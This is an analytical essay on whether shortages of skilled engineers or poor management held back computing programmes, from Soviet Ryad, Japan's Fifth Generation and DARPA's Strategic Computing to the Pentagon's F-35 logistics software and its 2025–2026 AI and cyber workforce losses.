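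The CIA still expected the Soviet effort to fail. Many of the universities training programmers had no computer, and none had a Ryad. Their courses also spent time on mathematics that Ryad's programming languages did not require. SAGE trainees, by contrast, had practised on the real machine. The CIA made its forecast halfway through the plan.

### What held up the Soviet machines

The CIA judged that Ryad was at least three years behind schedule in 1973. It inferred from Soviet statements that the goal was 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, but it expected a few hundred. It also calculated what 3,000 of the simplest machines would require. The last column of the table below applies the smallest-input model to those figures, on the generous assumption that Ryad would get the country's whole output of each part.

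| Part | Needed for 3,000 machines | Soviet output in 1972 | Machines that output would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million | 1,500–2,400 |
| Memory cores | 6 billion | 2 billion | 1,000 |
| Magnetic disc units | 10,000 | Negligible | Almost none |

On these figures, the lack of disc units would have stopped mass production however many programmers the country had. Military equipment also competed for the same circuits. The largest model in the first plan, the ES-1060, was delayed, and accounts of the reason differ, though both may be true. In the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's history, a later chief designer writes that the planners postponed it for lack of staff and money. Bodrova and colleagues quote a government report that blames the electronics ministry for not having the components ready.

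By June 1969 the government was also providing only about 36% of the money it had planned for the new factories. Bodrova and colleagues treat this as a leading cause of failure, alongside poor planning, a shortage of specialists, software problems and weak coordination with the other socialist countries. They found that government bodies tended to blame one another, so no single report is reliable on its own. The reports also include more mundane reasons. In 1971 the main obstacle to installing computers was that customers had not prepared the buildings, and factories made only five of the 20 ES-1020 machines planned for that year.

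Six countries took part in Ryad, and a Soviet planning official counted 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers on the programme. A Soviet planning report of January 1972 put the number of developers at about 10,000, 6,000 of them in the Soviet Union. The two counts probably define the work differently. The CIA noted that the American computer industry employed 172,000 people in 1972, when it made more than 20,000 computers to the Soviet Union's 1,300. Dorodnitsyn had estimated the cost of developing Ryad at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, against about $5 billion for System/360.

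Part of the problem was how the state used the many people involved. The CIA cites a complaint in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, that skilled workers were scattered among institutes and ministries that duplicated each other's research. Sulim had tried to form the Moscow institute by merging existing ones, but their directors refused, partly because they were busy with older machines and partly because they feared losing their independence. The country had experienced designers, but the ministry could not get them to work on its most important project.

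### Japan's researchers on loan

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992, and a smaller follow-on ended in March 1995. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a new kind of computer that would reason from stored knowledge, and it set up an institute, ICOT, for the purpose. According to ICOT's statement *Aim of the Project*, its researchers treated logical inference as the core of the machine, wrote programs as sets of logical statements, and ran them on many processors at once.

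Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That headcount leaves out most of the people who worked on the project. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) gives staff numbers for the project's last years, including staff at contractors to ICOT, the institute that ran it.

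| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Staff at ICOT | Staff from contractors | Budget per person (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 | 12 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 | 14 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 | 14 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 | 14 |

Staff numbers fell almost in step with the budget, so money determined how many people worked on the project in these years. The figures for the 1980s might look different, but a project that could call on 500 people in companies was not obviously short of staff.

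ICOT's researchers were mostly on secondment from computer companies. MITI gained experienced people without a recruitment drive, and the companies got back staff who had worked on new technology. But the secondments were temporary, and by 1992 the companies wanted their staff back. Many had been at ICOT for four or five years, which Uchida says was longer than usual. If each person stays four years, an institute of 90 must replace 22 or 23 people a year, an attrition rate of 25 per cent, higher than SDC's in 1958.

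ICOT suffered less from turnover than SDC because its replacements were experienced. It recruited about 20 new researchers for the follow-on project, many of whom had already worked on the Fifth Generation at their own companies. But it had to negotiate with both the researchers and their employers, and it could not settle its detailed research topics until it knew whom it could keep. About 30 researchers from ICOT and the companies moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997), a journal article on the project, judged a temporary institute with seconded researchers to be effective.

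Accounts of the project's disappointments mostly concern the technology. Nearly all its important software ran only on special machines with about 1,000 processors, which hardly anyone outside the project had. A MITI-appointed committee rated the results highly as research but judged them too far from market needs for companies to sell within a few years. Uchida, who worked at ICOT and had reason to defend it, also describes the dependence on special machines as an obstacle.

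The follow-on project also suggests that staffing was not the problem, because a small team of about 90 people removed much of the obstacle once managers decided to make the software run on ordinary computers. The team released a version for single-processor machines in November 1993, seven months after the project began, and a first version for parallel machines in September 1994.

Whether Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project failed depends on what it was for. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the criticism that it produced nothing commercial, on the grounds that its aim was basic research for the international community. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a common framework for designing hardware and software. On that view, there is no failure to attribute to a shortage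 of engineers.

### Britain's Alvey programme

Britain launched the Alvey programme in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese project. It paid companies and universities to do joint research on software engineering, advanced chips, knowledge-based systems and the ways people interact with computers. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, gives its budget as £350 million over five years. The staff came from the participating companies and universities, so Alvey drew on the same engineers the rest of the industry wanted.

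British ministers believed there were too few skilled engineers. John Butcher, a junior industry minister, chaired an Information Technology Skills Shortages Committee, which was about to publish its third and final report when he answered a question in Parliament in July 1985. Hansard's *Information technology skills shortages*, the record of that exchange, shows that further action was to pass partly to a new skills agency set up by the education foundation of the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' organisation.

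Three reports in quick succession are good evidence that the government was worried about the shortage, but they concern the whole industry. Evidence that a shortage of engineers limited Alvey would include projects that started late because posts could not be filled, or grant money that went unspent for the same reason. The programme's own accounts could also miss some of the harm. If companies moved engineers from commercial work to Alvey projects, the programme could have met its staffing targets while the country gained less research than it paid for. Training more graduates would not have helped much in the first years, since a degree takes at least three years.

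### Strategic Computing in the United States

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in the same year as Alvey and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it chose three military applications to drive the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so university groups and defence contractors had to supply the researchers.

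The standard history of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative is *Strategic Computing* (2002), by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. They conclude that the initiative produced useful technology but never achieved machine intelligence, mainly because of poor coordination. DARPA hoped to advance chips, computer designs and AI software together and then combine them, but the shared goal did not make the separate projects fit together.

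AI was a small field in 1983, so a sudden rise in funding could easily have created more posts than there were trained researchers to fill them. That is a reason to suspect a shortage, but it doesn't establish one. Even filling every post might not have brought DARPA closer to its goal, because nobody in the 1980s knew how to build a machine that could reason as the agency hoped, and the computers of the time were far too slow for the methods that later worked in vision and speech. More researchers might have produced more components without making it easier to combine them into a complete system.

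### Where people were the limit

A shortage of skilled people was probably the main limit in only one part of one programme, the Soviet work on software for the Ryad computers between about 1969 and 1973. Some finished machines stood unused for lack of software while Soviet programmers were still adapting IBM's operating systems. The ministry's practice of shipping incomplete systems was also partly to blame.

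A shortage of skilled staff was one of several constraints on Ryad as a whole. Problems with disc units, circuits and money would each have kept production far below the plan, and the state made poor use of the designers it had. Unlike SAGE, the Soviet programme had too few machines for trainees to learn on, which made the shortage of programmers worse.

The evidence does not show a talent bottleneck in the other three programmes. It suggests that Japan did not have one, because staff numbers followed the budget and the main obstacle was a choice of technology. Britain had a widely reported skills shortage, but without a demonstrated effect on Alvey. In the American Strategic Computing programme, overambitious goals and poor coordination explain the result well enough that a shortage of researchers would add little to the explanation.

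Copying and secondment both saved time, but both depended on skilled people whom others had already trained. The Soviet Union copied IBM's operating system instead of writing its own, but it still needed hundreds of programmers to adapt it, and every customer needed more programmers to use it. Secondment worked for Japan because its computer companies already employed the researchers and were willing to lend them. Britain could not have relied on secondment as much in 1985 if its companies were as short of engineers as ministers believed.

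## Defence software: too few engineers or poor management

In 1983, the year DARPA began Strategic Computing, the Pentagon also drew up a programme to improve its software, called STARS (Software Technology for Adaptable, Reliable Systems). The software in its aircraft, missiles and ships often arrived late, cost more than planned and did not do what users needed. The programme's planners listed a serious shortage of skilled people among the main causes. Four years later, a panel of outside experts concluded that the main cause was management. If the panel was right, recruiting and training more programmers, the remedy for a shortage, would achieve little until the Pentagon changed how it set requirements and wrote contracts.

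### The shortage that STARS set out to fix

STARS grew out of a plan that MITRE, the nonprofit created to finish SAGE, had helped the Pentagon write two years earlier. Redwine, Siegel and Berglass (1981), in *Candidate R&D Thrusts for the Software Technology Initiative*, counted about 240,000 programmers in the United States in 1980 and warned that demand was growing faster than supply. Industry salaries were drawing people out of government and universities, which left fewer people to teach newcomers. A typical staff member stayed in one job for less than 24 months, while a typical software project lasted more than 40. At that rate, a team of 50 would lose at least 25 people a year and have to take on about 83 newcomers before finishing its project.

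The Department of Defense's *Software Technology for Adaptable Reliable Systems (STARS) Program Strategy* (1983) estimated the national shortage at 50,000 to 100,000 software professionals and forecast that it would grow to between 860,000 and 1,000,000 by 1990 if nobody acted.

The forecast shortage of 860,000 is hard to believe. Another estimate from the period put the number of computer specialists at 299,000 in 1982, growing by about 5 per cent a year, which would make about 440,000 by 1990. A shortage of 860,000 would mean that employers wanted three times as many people as existed. The two estimates may cover different occupations, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The forecast also covered the whole country, so it is weak evidence of how many people the Pentagon lacked.

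The planners also cited an estimate, which they called conservative, that existing techniques could make the Pentagon's software work four times as productive. If every employer had achieved the same gain, the country would have needed at most about 360,000 people in 1990, and the gap would have vanished. By the planners' own figures, then, much of the shortage came from employers using the programmers they already had poorly.

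A companion document, the Department of Defense's *Functional Task Area Strategy for Human Resources* (1983), set out the remedies. The Pentagon would first spend nine months surveying which software skills its people had. It would then draw up job descriptions and career paths, certify software engineers, and offer scholarships and training courses. Staff would go on exchange to companies and universities for three months to two years, and 12 to 15 of them would teach or do research at universities. From 1986 the Pentagon would also support about three new university programmes in software engineering each year. Only three American institutions offered a master's degree in the subject at the time.

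These measures could have raised the skill of the existing staff, but they were far too small to close a gap of 50,000 people. They also did not address the main reasons people left. Redwine and colleagues had blamed low pay, weak project leadership and a career ladder that forced good technicians to become managers. The 1983 planners insisted that the career paths they proposed were only recommendations and that they were not trying to force any change in the Pentagon's personnel system.

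The Pentagon never properly tried most of these remedies. By 1987 the armed services had still not acted on repeated advice to survey skills and create careers for software staff. The number of officers qualified in software had stayed about the same for a decade, while software spending grew rapidly.

### The case that management was to blame

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the major problems with military software were "not technical problems, but management problems". Its chairman, Frederick Brooks, had managed the development of IBM's System/360 and its operating system.

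Its main argument was that users of a large system cannot say in advance exactly what it should do. They need to try an early version and then revise the requirements. Under Pentagon rules, officials instead wrote a full specification, invited bids and waited for delivery. The task force wanted requirements to stay open until about a third of the way through a project. More programmers would not have solved this problem, because they would have been working faster from the same flawed specification.

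Critics also blamed the Pentagon's contracts. The Pentagon regarded a 10 per cent profit on software as high, while the computer industry considered it too low. If a company on a fixed-price contract worked efficiently and made more than expected, auditors could cut its profit afterwards. Only about two dozen companies regularly took on large military software projects. Programmers were scarce throughout the economy, but the Pentagon made its own shortage worse by being a poor customer.

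The task force also found mismanagement. In 1983 the Pentagon had ordered new military systems to use the programming language Ada before the tools for it were ready, so nobody could follow the order. STARS had gone for more than a year without a permanent manager and relied partly on part-time volunteers. Brooks noted in a covering letter that STARS had since improved under a new director.

The task force did, however, describe technically skilled leaders who understood the military use of a system as the "limiting resource". It saw a shortage of talent among the officials who specified and bought software, not among those who wrote it. It advised the Pentagon to assume that this shortage would last and to move qualified officers from writing software to buying it.

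The advice to have officers oversee contractors instead of writing software themselves rests on a staffing ratio. In the best military projects, the government's own software staff numbered about 10 per cent of the contractor's, within a range of 5 to 15 per cent. At 10 per cent, a hundred officers could oversee a thousand programmers instead of doing a hundred people's work. Contractors would have to recruit those programmers, but the national supply was growing much faster than the Pentagon's. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 1,544 in 1970 to 20,267 in 1982.

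The 10 per cent figure came from the experience of MITRE and the defence contractor TRW. Both had a member on the task force, as did IBM's defence division, and all three stood to gain if the Pentagon stopped writing its own software. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though the advice may still be right. TRW's member, Barry Boehm, had also written an article that the STARS planners cited for their estimate of the shortfall, so the two camps were not entirely separate.

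A DARPA spokesman's immediate response was that the agency had no plans to make the recommended changes, though it would consider them, according to a magazine report relayed in Neff (1987), *Task Force Report on DOD software research*.

### Why adding people can make a late project later

Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, comes from *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects. Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from colleagues who would otherwise be finishing it. A larger team also spends more time coordinating its work.

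If everyone in a team of n people has to talk to everyone else, the number of channels between them is

n(n − 1)/2

A team of five has 10 channels of communication, one for each pair of people, and a team of 50 has 1,225, more than 120 times as many. Suppose each pair needs 15 minutes a week to coordinate and everyone works 40 hours a week.

| Team size | Channels | Hours each person spends coordinating | Hours of other work by the whole team |
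|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 195 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12.25 | 1,388 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 19.75 | 1,620 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 24.75 | 1,525 |

In this example the team's output peaks at about 80 people. Beyond that, each new person takes more working time from the others than they add. The 1981 planners had noticed the same effect, warning that everyone lost working time to meetings when managers replaced scarce qualified staff with many unqualified ones.

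New hires need training, so adding them late can delay a project. Suppose ten people have 20 person-months of work left and will finish in two months. The manager adds five newcomers, who produce nothing for two months and each take up half of one experienced colleague's time. The team then completes 15 person-months of work in the first two months and needs another third of a month for the rest. With 120 person-months left, the same five newcomers would cut the remaining time from twelve months to nine. The break-even point is three months of remaining work for the original team, and time spent on extra communication channels would raise it.

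Brooks's law therefore does not hold when a project hires early, when newcomers already know the system, or when they can work without talking to most of the others. Managers can reduce communication channels by dividing the work well. Fifty people in ten teams of five, with only the team leaders talking across teams, have 145 channels instead of 1,225. SDC could add hundreds of beginners to SAGE partly because about half its programmers worked at separate sites and the others each specialised in one stage of the job.

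High turnover makes a project lose effort to newcomers even if its team never grows. On the same assumptions, the 83 newcomers who pass through the 50-person team over 40 months would take up about an eighth of the project's effort.

### The F-35's logistics software

Officials and auditors have blamed both management and a lack of programmers for problems with a modern system, the F-35 fighter's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS). ALIS has more than 65 applications, which track each aircraft's parts and maintenance and support supply, mission planning and training. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's main contractor, builds ALIS. GAO has estimated the system's lifetime cost at more than $16.7 billion, according to Reuters' *F-35 logistics system to be reinvented and renamed, official says*.

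Development of the system began in 2002. The Pentagon had planned to finish the version it needed to complete the aircraft's development tests by 2010, but that version arrived in September 2018, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). In 2016, GAO had also warned that faults in the system could take the whole fleet offline (Fortune, 2016).

Missing or incorrect electronic records for spare parts often led ALIS to flag aircraft for grounding when mechanics knew they were safe. At one base, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 had no electronic record. In September 2019 ALIS had about 4,700 open faults, about a third of which dated from 2017 or earlier. Lockheed Martin was closing faults faster than before, but testers and users were finding new ones even faster.

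These faults created extra work for the people using and supporting ALIS. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on workarounds, about as much as 22 people work in a year. Another location had assigned 20 people full time to tracking ALIS problems. One Air Force location was using eight contractor employees for each squadron server and still found that too few. The Marine Corps had planned to run ALIS with its own personnel, but at one base it struggled to develop and keep people with the right expertise, so it brought in contractors. Poor software helped cause these staff shortages, and may itself have resulted from a shortage of staff.

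GAO found some evidence that the developers were short-handed. Pentagon contracting officials and Lockheed Martin representatives said that ALIS was held back because a limited number of programmers had to divide their time between repairing it and adding features. They did not say that Lockheed Martin had failed to find programmers at the pay it offered, as it would have in a labour shortage. The team could also have been too small because the budget paid for too few posts. In 2017 the Air Force Digital Service, a small team of technical specialists, had suggested halting work on new features and rethinking the old design choices behind many of the faults, which needed no new staff.

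The evidence of poor management is stronger. The programme office never specified in detail what ALIS should do for pilots and mechanics, and it let Lockheed Martin lead the development. Officials admitted giving the airframe priority. They set no standards for how well ALIS should perform, so testers could check only whether each version was better than the last. In 2014 GAO recommended setting such standards and the Pentagon agreed, but five years later it still had no date for finishing them.

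### The Air Force's own programmers

Some officials concluded that the military should write more of its software itself. In 2017 the Air Force cancelled a Northrop Grumman contract to modernise its air operations centres, which plan and direct air campaigns, after the estimated cost had roughly doubled to about $745 million. A small team of airmen and engineers from the software company Pivotal had built a tool for planning refuelling flights at the centre in Qatar, where staff had been using a whiteboard. The tool took about four months to build and cost about $2 million. The Air Force set up a software unit, Kessel Run, to develop software the same way, and it later grew to more than a thousand service members, civil servants and contractors.

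The two costs are not comparable, because the tool did one job and Northrop Grumman had to modernise a whole system. Even so, the tool's success fits the task force's 1987 advice to put a minimal version into use and extend it based on experience. It is weaker evidence about staffing, because the Air Force changed the people, the method and the contract at the same time, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

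The Defense Innovation Board, another panel of outside advisers, addressed both the shortage of engineers and poor management in its 2019 study *Software Is Never Done*, which Congress had ordered. It argued that the Pentagon should judge software programmes mainly by how quickly they deliver working code to users. It recommended a separate procedure for buying software, which the Pentagon introduced in 2020, and better careers for technical staff. It also wanted each armed service to have its own software units, whereas Brooks's task force had wanted the services to do much less of their own programming.

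The two panels differed over how to use scarce technical officers. Officers who write software produce less than they could oversee as buyers, but the experience helps them judge a contractor's work later. A service could get some of both benefits by rotating officers between coding units and programme offices. This would work only if enough of them stayed after learning to code, and many SAGE programmers left.

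By 2018 the Air Force was trying its own approach to ALIS in a project called Mad Hatter. Teams of Air Force and contractor programmers worked directly with mechanics from one squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The project had cost $15.8 million by September 2019. The F-35 programme office had meanwhile spent $12.4 million on a separate redesign, and Lockheed Martin had spent $45 million of its own money on a third. GAO mainly criticised the Pentagon for having no strategy to coordinate the three efforts and for not agreeing on their goals, risks or costs. Adding programmers would not have settled which design the Pentagon wanted.

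In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a successor to the F-35's ALIS software, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). Acquisition Talk's *F-35's ALIS software updates, indecision, culture clash* (2020) describes it as government-led, with support from Kessel Run, Lockheed Martin and an Air Force unit at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The plan was to move a first squadron to ODIN in autumn 2021 and every unit by December 2022.

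The move took far longer, and Lockheed Martin remained central to it. A $47.6 million Navy order covers the company's continued work on both ALIS and ODIN, due for completion in December 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software*. While the redesign was under way, a GAO official told Federal News Network that ODIN was really an evolution of ALIS and that it was too early to judge it.

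In April 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO documents showing that it now had performance measures for ODIN, including how quickly mechanics could complete certain tasks and how the system affected aircraft readiness. GAO accepted that this met its recommendations, nearly twelve years after it first asked for such measures.

### What separates the two diagnoses

The delay in writing those measures is some of the clearest evidence that management was at fault. The work required a decision to do it and a few people who understood the system, not hundreds of programmers. The Pentagon also finished the measures when staff may have been harder to find, since programme officials had told GAO that a reduced workforce was one of the risks to their plans for the F-35. A lack of engineers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the delay.

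GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) supports the same diagnosis, describing failures that had little to do with programming. The programme office paid contractors incentive fees for levels of readiness that did not match what the armed services required. The Pentagon also never secured all the technical data that its mechanics need, so they cannot repair significant corrosion without contractors' help. In 2014 GAO recommended a strategy for such data, which the Pentagon has still not fully carried out.

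The F-35's poor readiness is weak evidence about ALIS or ODIN, however. The share of time that American F-35s could fly and perform at least one mission fell from 67 per cent in the 2021 financial year to 44 per cent in 2025. Officials blamed scarce parts, corrosion and late software for newly delivered aircraft. Two bases that tried to measure the effect of ALIS itself found that it had grounded aircraft for 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent of possible flying hours. Both figures are probably too low, because commanders sometimes overrode the system and mechanics spent many hours working around it.

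The evidence for a shortage is strongest inside government. If the number of qualified officers stayed flat for a decade while software spending rose, each officer had more to oversee. The task force found that few programme offices had enough software staff, and it blamed this largely on the shortage of qualified people. The shortage could therefore be partly responsible for poor contract management, because a manager without technical staff may not know that a requirement is vague or a design is out of date.

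A better test would compare similar programmes under the same rules and contractor after one had gained qualified government engineers. If that programme then wrote clearer requirements and found faults earlier, a shortage of engineers would have caused some of the bad management. Neither ALIS nor Kessel Run allows that comparison.

### Buying software without engineers

A government that lacks engineers can still do parts of the job well. Its lawyers and contract officers can insist on rights to technical data, pay fees only for results that users want, and let a contractor deliver in stages. ALIS suffered from failures at these tasks as well as technical ones. But a government still needs technical staff, independent of the supplier, to judge which data the mechanics will need in ten years, whether a prototype can grow into the full system, and whether to believe a claim that the software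 is nearly finished.

The government may need only a modest number of software staff to oversee its contractors. By the task force's ratio, a contractor with 500 programmers needs 25 to 75 government software staff to oversee it, or 5 to 15 per cent. The Air Force's advisers at SDC numbered about 6 per cent of the company's SAGE programmers, near the bottom of that range. Meeting the ratio does not guarantee effective oversight, because the staff also need authority. They are of little use if the programme office has already let the contractor decide what to build.

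Outside advisers can make up for some of the shortage, and the task force accepted that understaffed programme offices would need them. They work best when they don't sell the product they are judging, which is one reason the Pentagon uses nonprofit research centres. But officials still have to choose the advisers, ask them the right questions and decide what to do when the advisers disagree with the contractor. The Air Force Digital Service gave the F-35 programme office sound technical advice about ALIS in 2017, but two years later the number of open faults was still rising.

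## How short of AI engineers the US and Chinese militaries are

The Pentagon does not know how many AI engineers it has, so it cannot say how many more it needs. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes no count either. Outsiders have to judge both militaries from indirect evidence, such as staff departures, job advertisements and contracts. The United States publishes much more of this information than China does.

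### The Pentagon's missing count

The 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a judgement rather than a measurement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It called the talent deficit "one of the greatest impediments" to being ready for AI, which is a little milder than the Commission's wording.

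To count a workforce, the Pentagon usually defines the work, marks each relevant post with a code in its personnel databases and adds up the codes. For AI, officials had written job descriptions and listed some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But nobody had been assigned to code the posts, set qualifications and update the guidance, and there was no timetable. Job titles are a poor substitute for codes, because one computer scientist may train models that find vehicles in drone video while another maintains a payroll system.

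GAO concluded that without the codes, the Pentagon could not effectively assess its AI workforce or forecast what it would need.

The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to code the AI posts by September 2026, a date that has now passed, and to finish the related guidance by the end of March 2027. It said it would need more money. In September 2025 GAO still listed two recommendations as open, one to assign responsibility for the work and one to set a timetable, and the Pentagon had given it no new information. GAO considered the third, on making personnel plans consistent, only partly addressed because the plans still used overlapping terms such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce".

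The Pentagon can measure a related gap, its shortage of cyber security staff, because it has already defined those jobs. In November 2026 Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's office, said the department had 79 defined cyber roles and was short 24,000 people out of about 240,000 (Vincent, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, 2026).

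Slow hiring alone could leave one post in ten empty, so a gap of that size does not establish a labour shortage. If a fifth of the staff left each year and the Pentagon took six months to fill each post, about a tenth of the posts would be empty at any time, however many qualified people applied. Halving the time to hire would roughly halve the gap without any rise in pay.

Beginners are not scarce. In July 2026 the Pentagon stopped taking applications for cyber apprenticeships early, after more than 15,000 people had applied (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). In the 1950s the builders of SAGE could similarly find plenty of people to train but few experienced programmers.

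Gorak also said that every cyber job would now require AI training. That may help staff use AI tools, but it will make AI specialists harder to count unless the Pentagon settles how it defines them. A network defender who has taken an AI course could be counted as a specialist without being able to build a model or judge a contractor's.

### The civilian staff cuts of 2025

The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, a drop of 10.7 per cent, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). A separate GAO audit, *Civilian Workforce* (2026), reports a fall from 793,155 to 714,780, or 9.9 per cent. Its totals are higher partly because it includes employees who were not being paid at the time, such as those on unpaid leave. Neither count includes contractors or uniformed personnel.

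The government chose this reduction. In early 2025 it offered employees a deferred resignation that let them stop work but keep their salary and benefits for several months before leaving. The Pentagon then made a similar offer and approved about 53,200 requests under the two schemes. It also froze civilian hiring from the end of February 2025, with exemptions for some jobs.

The hiring freeze mattered about as much as the resignations. The Pentagon hired 33,781 civilians in 2025, compared with an average of about 93,000 a year from 2016 to 2024. If it had hired at the usual rate and the same number of people had left, its workforce would have shrunk by about 19,000 instead of 78,000.

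Headcount also fell months after many of the departing employees had stopped working. The largest monthly fall, about 41,000 people, came in September 2025, when most deferred resignations took effect. Dawn Locke, the GAO director who led the government-wide review, said employees who took the offer usually spent five to nine months on paid leave, according to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog review sheds new light on DOGE’s downsizing impacts at DOD*.

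Nobody has properly assessed how the cuts affected the Pentagon's work. US law requires the department to analyse how a planned reduction would affect seven things, including workload, readiness and lethality. GAO found that the 12 parts of the department it examined had done some analysis but had not consistently covered all seven. Officials blamed short deadlines, changing guidance and unreliable data. About 550 Army employees listed in the records as wanting to resign said they had never applied.

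The department then built some of the cuts into its 2026 budget request without fully analysing their effects. Officials told GAO of early benefits, such as better organisation, and of problems, such as strained capacity. In May 2026 GAO found that the department had no plan to learn from the cuts. GAO recommended that it make one, and the department agreed.

The cuts also made vacancies a worse guide to the Pentagon's needs. The Navy told managers in guidance to abolish one post for each person who applied to resign under the government-wide offer, even if it refused the application. If 100 people applied and the Navy approved 73, the average rate across the department, it would lose 73 people and 100 posts, so its vacancy count would fall by 27.

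### How many AI specialists left

No published figure shows how many of the people who left were AI specialists, and without the codes the Pentagon has no reliable way to produce one. The closest counts cover wider groups. Between 20 January and the end of December 2025, 19,519 federal employees in IT, computing, data science and telecommunications left, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Few agencies replaced them, so the net loss was 17,228. The Defense Department was among the six agencies that lost the most IT managers and specialists. It lost about 7,600 IT employees, according to Terrill's *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026).

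Terrill also cites GAO's figure of 24,366 departures from the Pentagon's "technical" occupations in a single quarter, but that group does not include engineers. Locke explained that it includes computer operators, dental assistants and data entry staff, whose jobs do not normally need a degree. Federal classifiers put engineers, computer scientists and data scientists in the "professional" group, along with doctors and lawyers, and most IT specialists in the "administrative" group. The table shows totals of GAO's figures for the second half of 2025.

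| Occupational group | Examples | Left | Hired | Departures per hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | Engineers, data scientists, doctors | 11,098 | 3,209 | 3.5 |
| Administrative | IT specialists, programme managers | 25,857 | 3,732 | 6.9 |
| Technical | Computer operators, dental assistants | 27,153 | 2,833 | 9.6 |

The Pentagon replaced professional staff at a higher rate than the others, but still lost more than three for each one it hired. The ratio for AI specialists could have been higher or lower than this average. Those with the best prospects outside government had the most to gain from an offer of several months' pay without work, so they may have left at a higher rate. But managers could ask to keep people in critical posts.

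The evidence on specialised offices is more relevant, but there is less of it. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Office of Naval Research, which funds and manages science for the Navy, shrank by more than 400 people, or about 14 per cent. The office employs scientists in many fields, so this too is only weak evidence about AI staff.

CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, lost senior and technical staff throughout 2025. In May, current and former officials told DefenseScoop about an exodus (*CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*). Those who left included the heads of mission analytics and of acquisitions and assurance, as well as the director of the Defense Digital Service and the director's team. The officials spoke anonymously, and some may have opposed the changes, but public records confirmed several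 departures by name. A spokesperson declined to say how many staff had accepted offers to leave.

Some of these losses were also deliberate. Officials wrote in the 2026 budget papers that CDAO's chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources", according to DefenseScoop. CDAO's leadership was also unstable, which new recruits could not have made up for. Douglas Matty became its third permanent head in April 2025 and left that December, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that a deputy would run the office until the Pentagon found a successor.

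The departures from CDAO are the best evidence that the military lost people who worked on AI. But before 2025 nobody had published how many AI specialists CDAO needed, so nobody can say whether the departures created a shortage or worsened an existing one.

### Pay, clearances and the wait to start work

The government began recruiting engineers soon after paying others to leave. In December 2025 it launched Tech Force to hire 1,000 technologists across federal agencies for two-year terms. In June 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, added War Force to recruit software engineers for the military alone. The Pentagon wants hundreds of them on top of Tech Force's 1,000, and CDAO plans to use the scheme extensively, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*.

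War Force engineers start at GS-14, the second highest of the 15 grades on the main federal pay scale, with salaries from $125,776. The scale is capped at $197,200 in 2026. The offer is competitive for a talented programmer early in a career, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so the cap makes it hardest to hire for the jobs that need the most experience.

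Federal recruiters have tried to work around the pay scale by changing who qualifies for its upper grades. Under the War Force notice on USAJOBS, the government's hiring website, applicants don't need a degree. They take a test of general abilities and a 90-minute coding test, and can use unpaid work to show they have the right experience. Anyone who passes can therefore start at a grade that federal staff normally reach after years of promotion.

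Security clearances shrink the pool of engineers and slow hiring. War Force applicants must be US citizens who can obtain a Secret or Top Secret clearance, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. That rules out the many foreign engineers who work for American AI companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, warns in *US Tech Force* that the clearance process could delay recruits by months and suggests that agencies grant interim clearances. It also notes that OPM recruits the fellows but other agencies must hire and pay them, which adds another source of delay.

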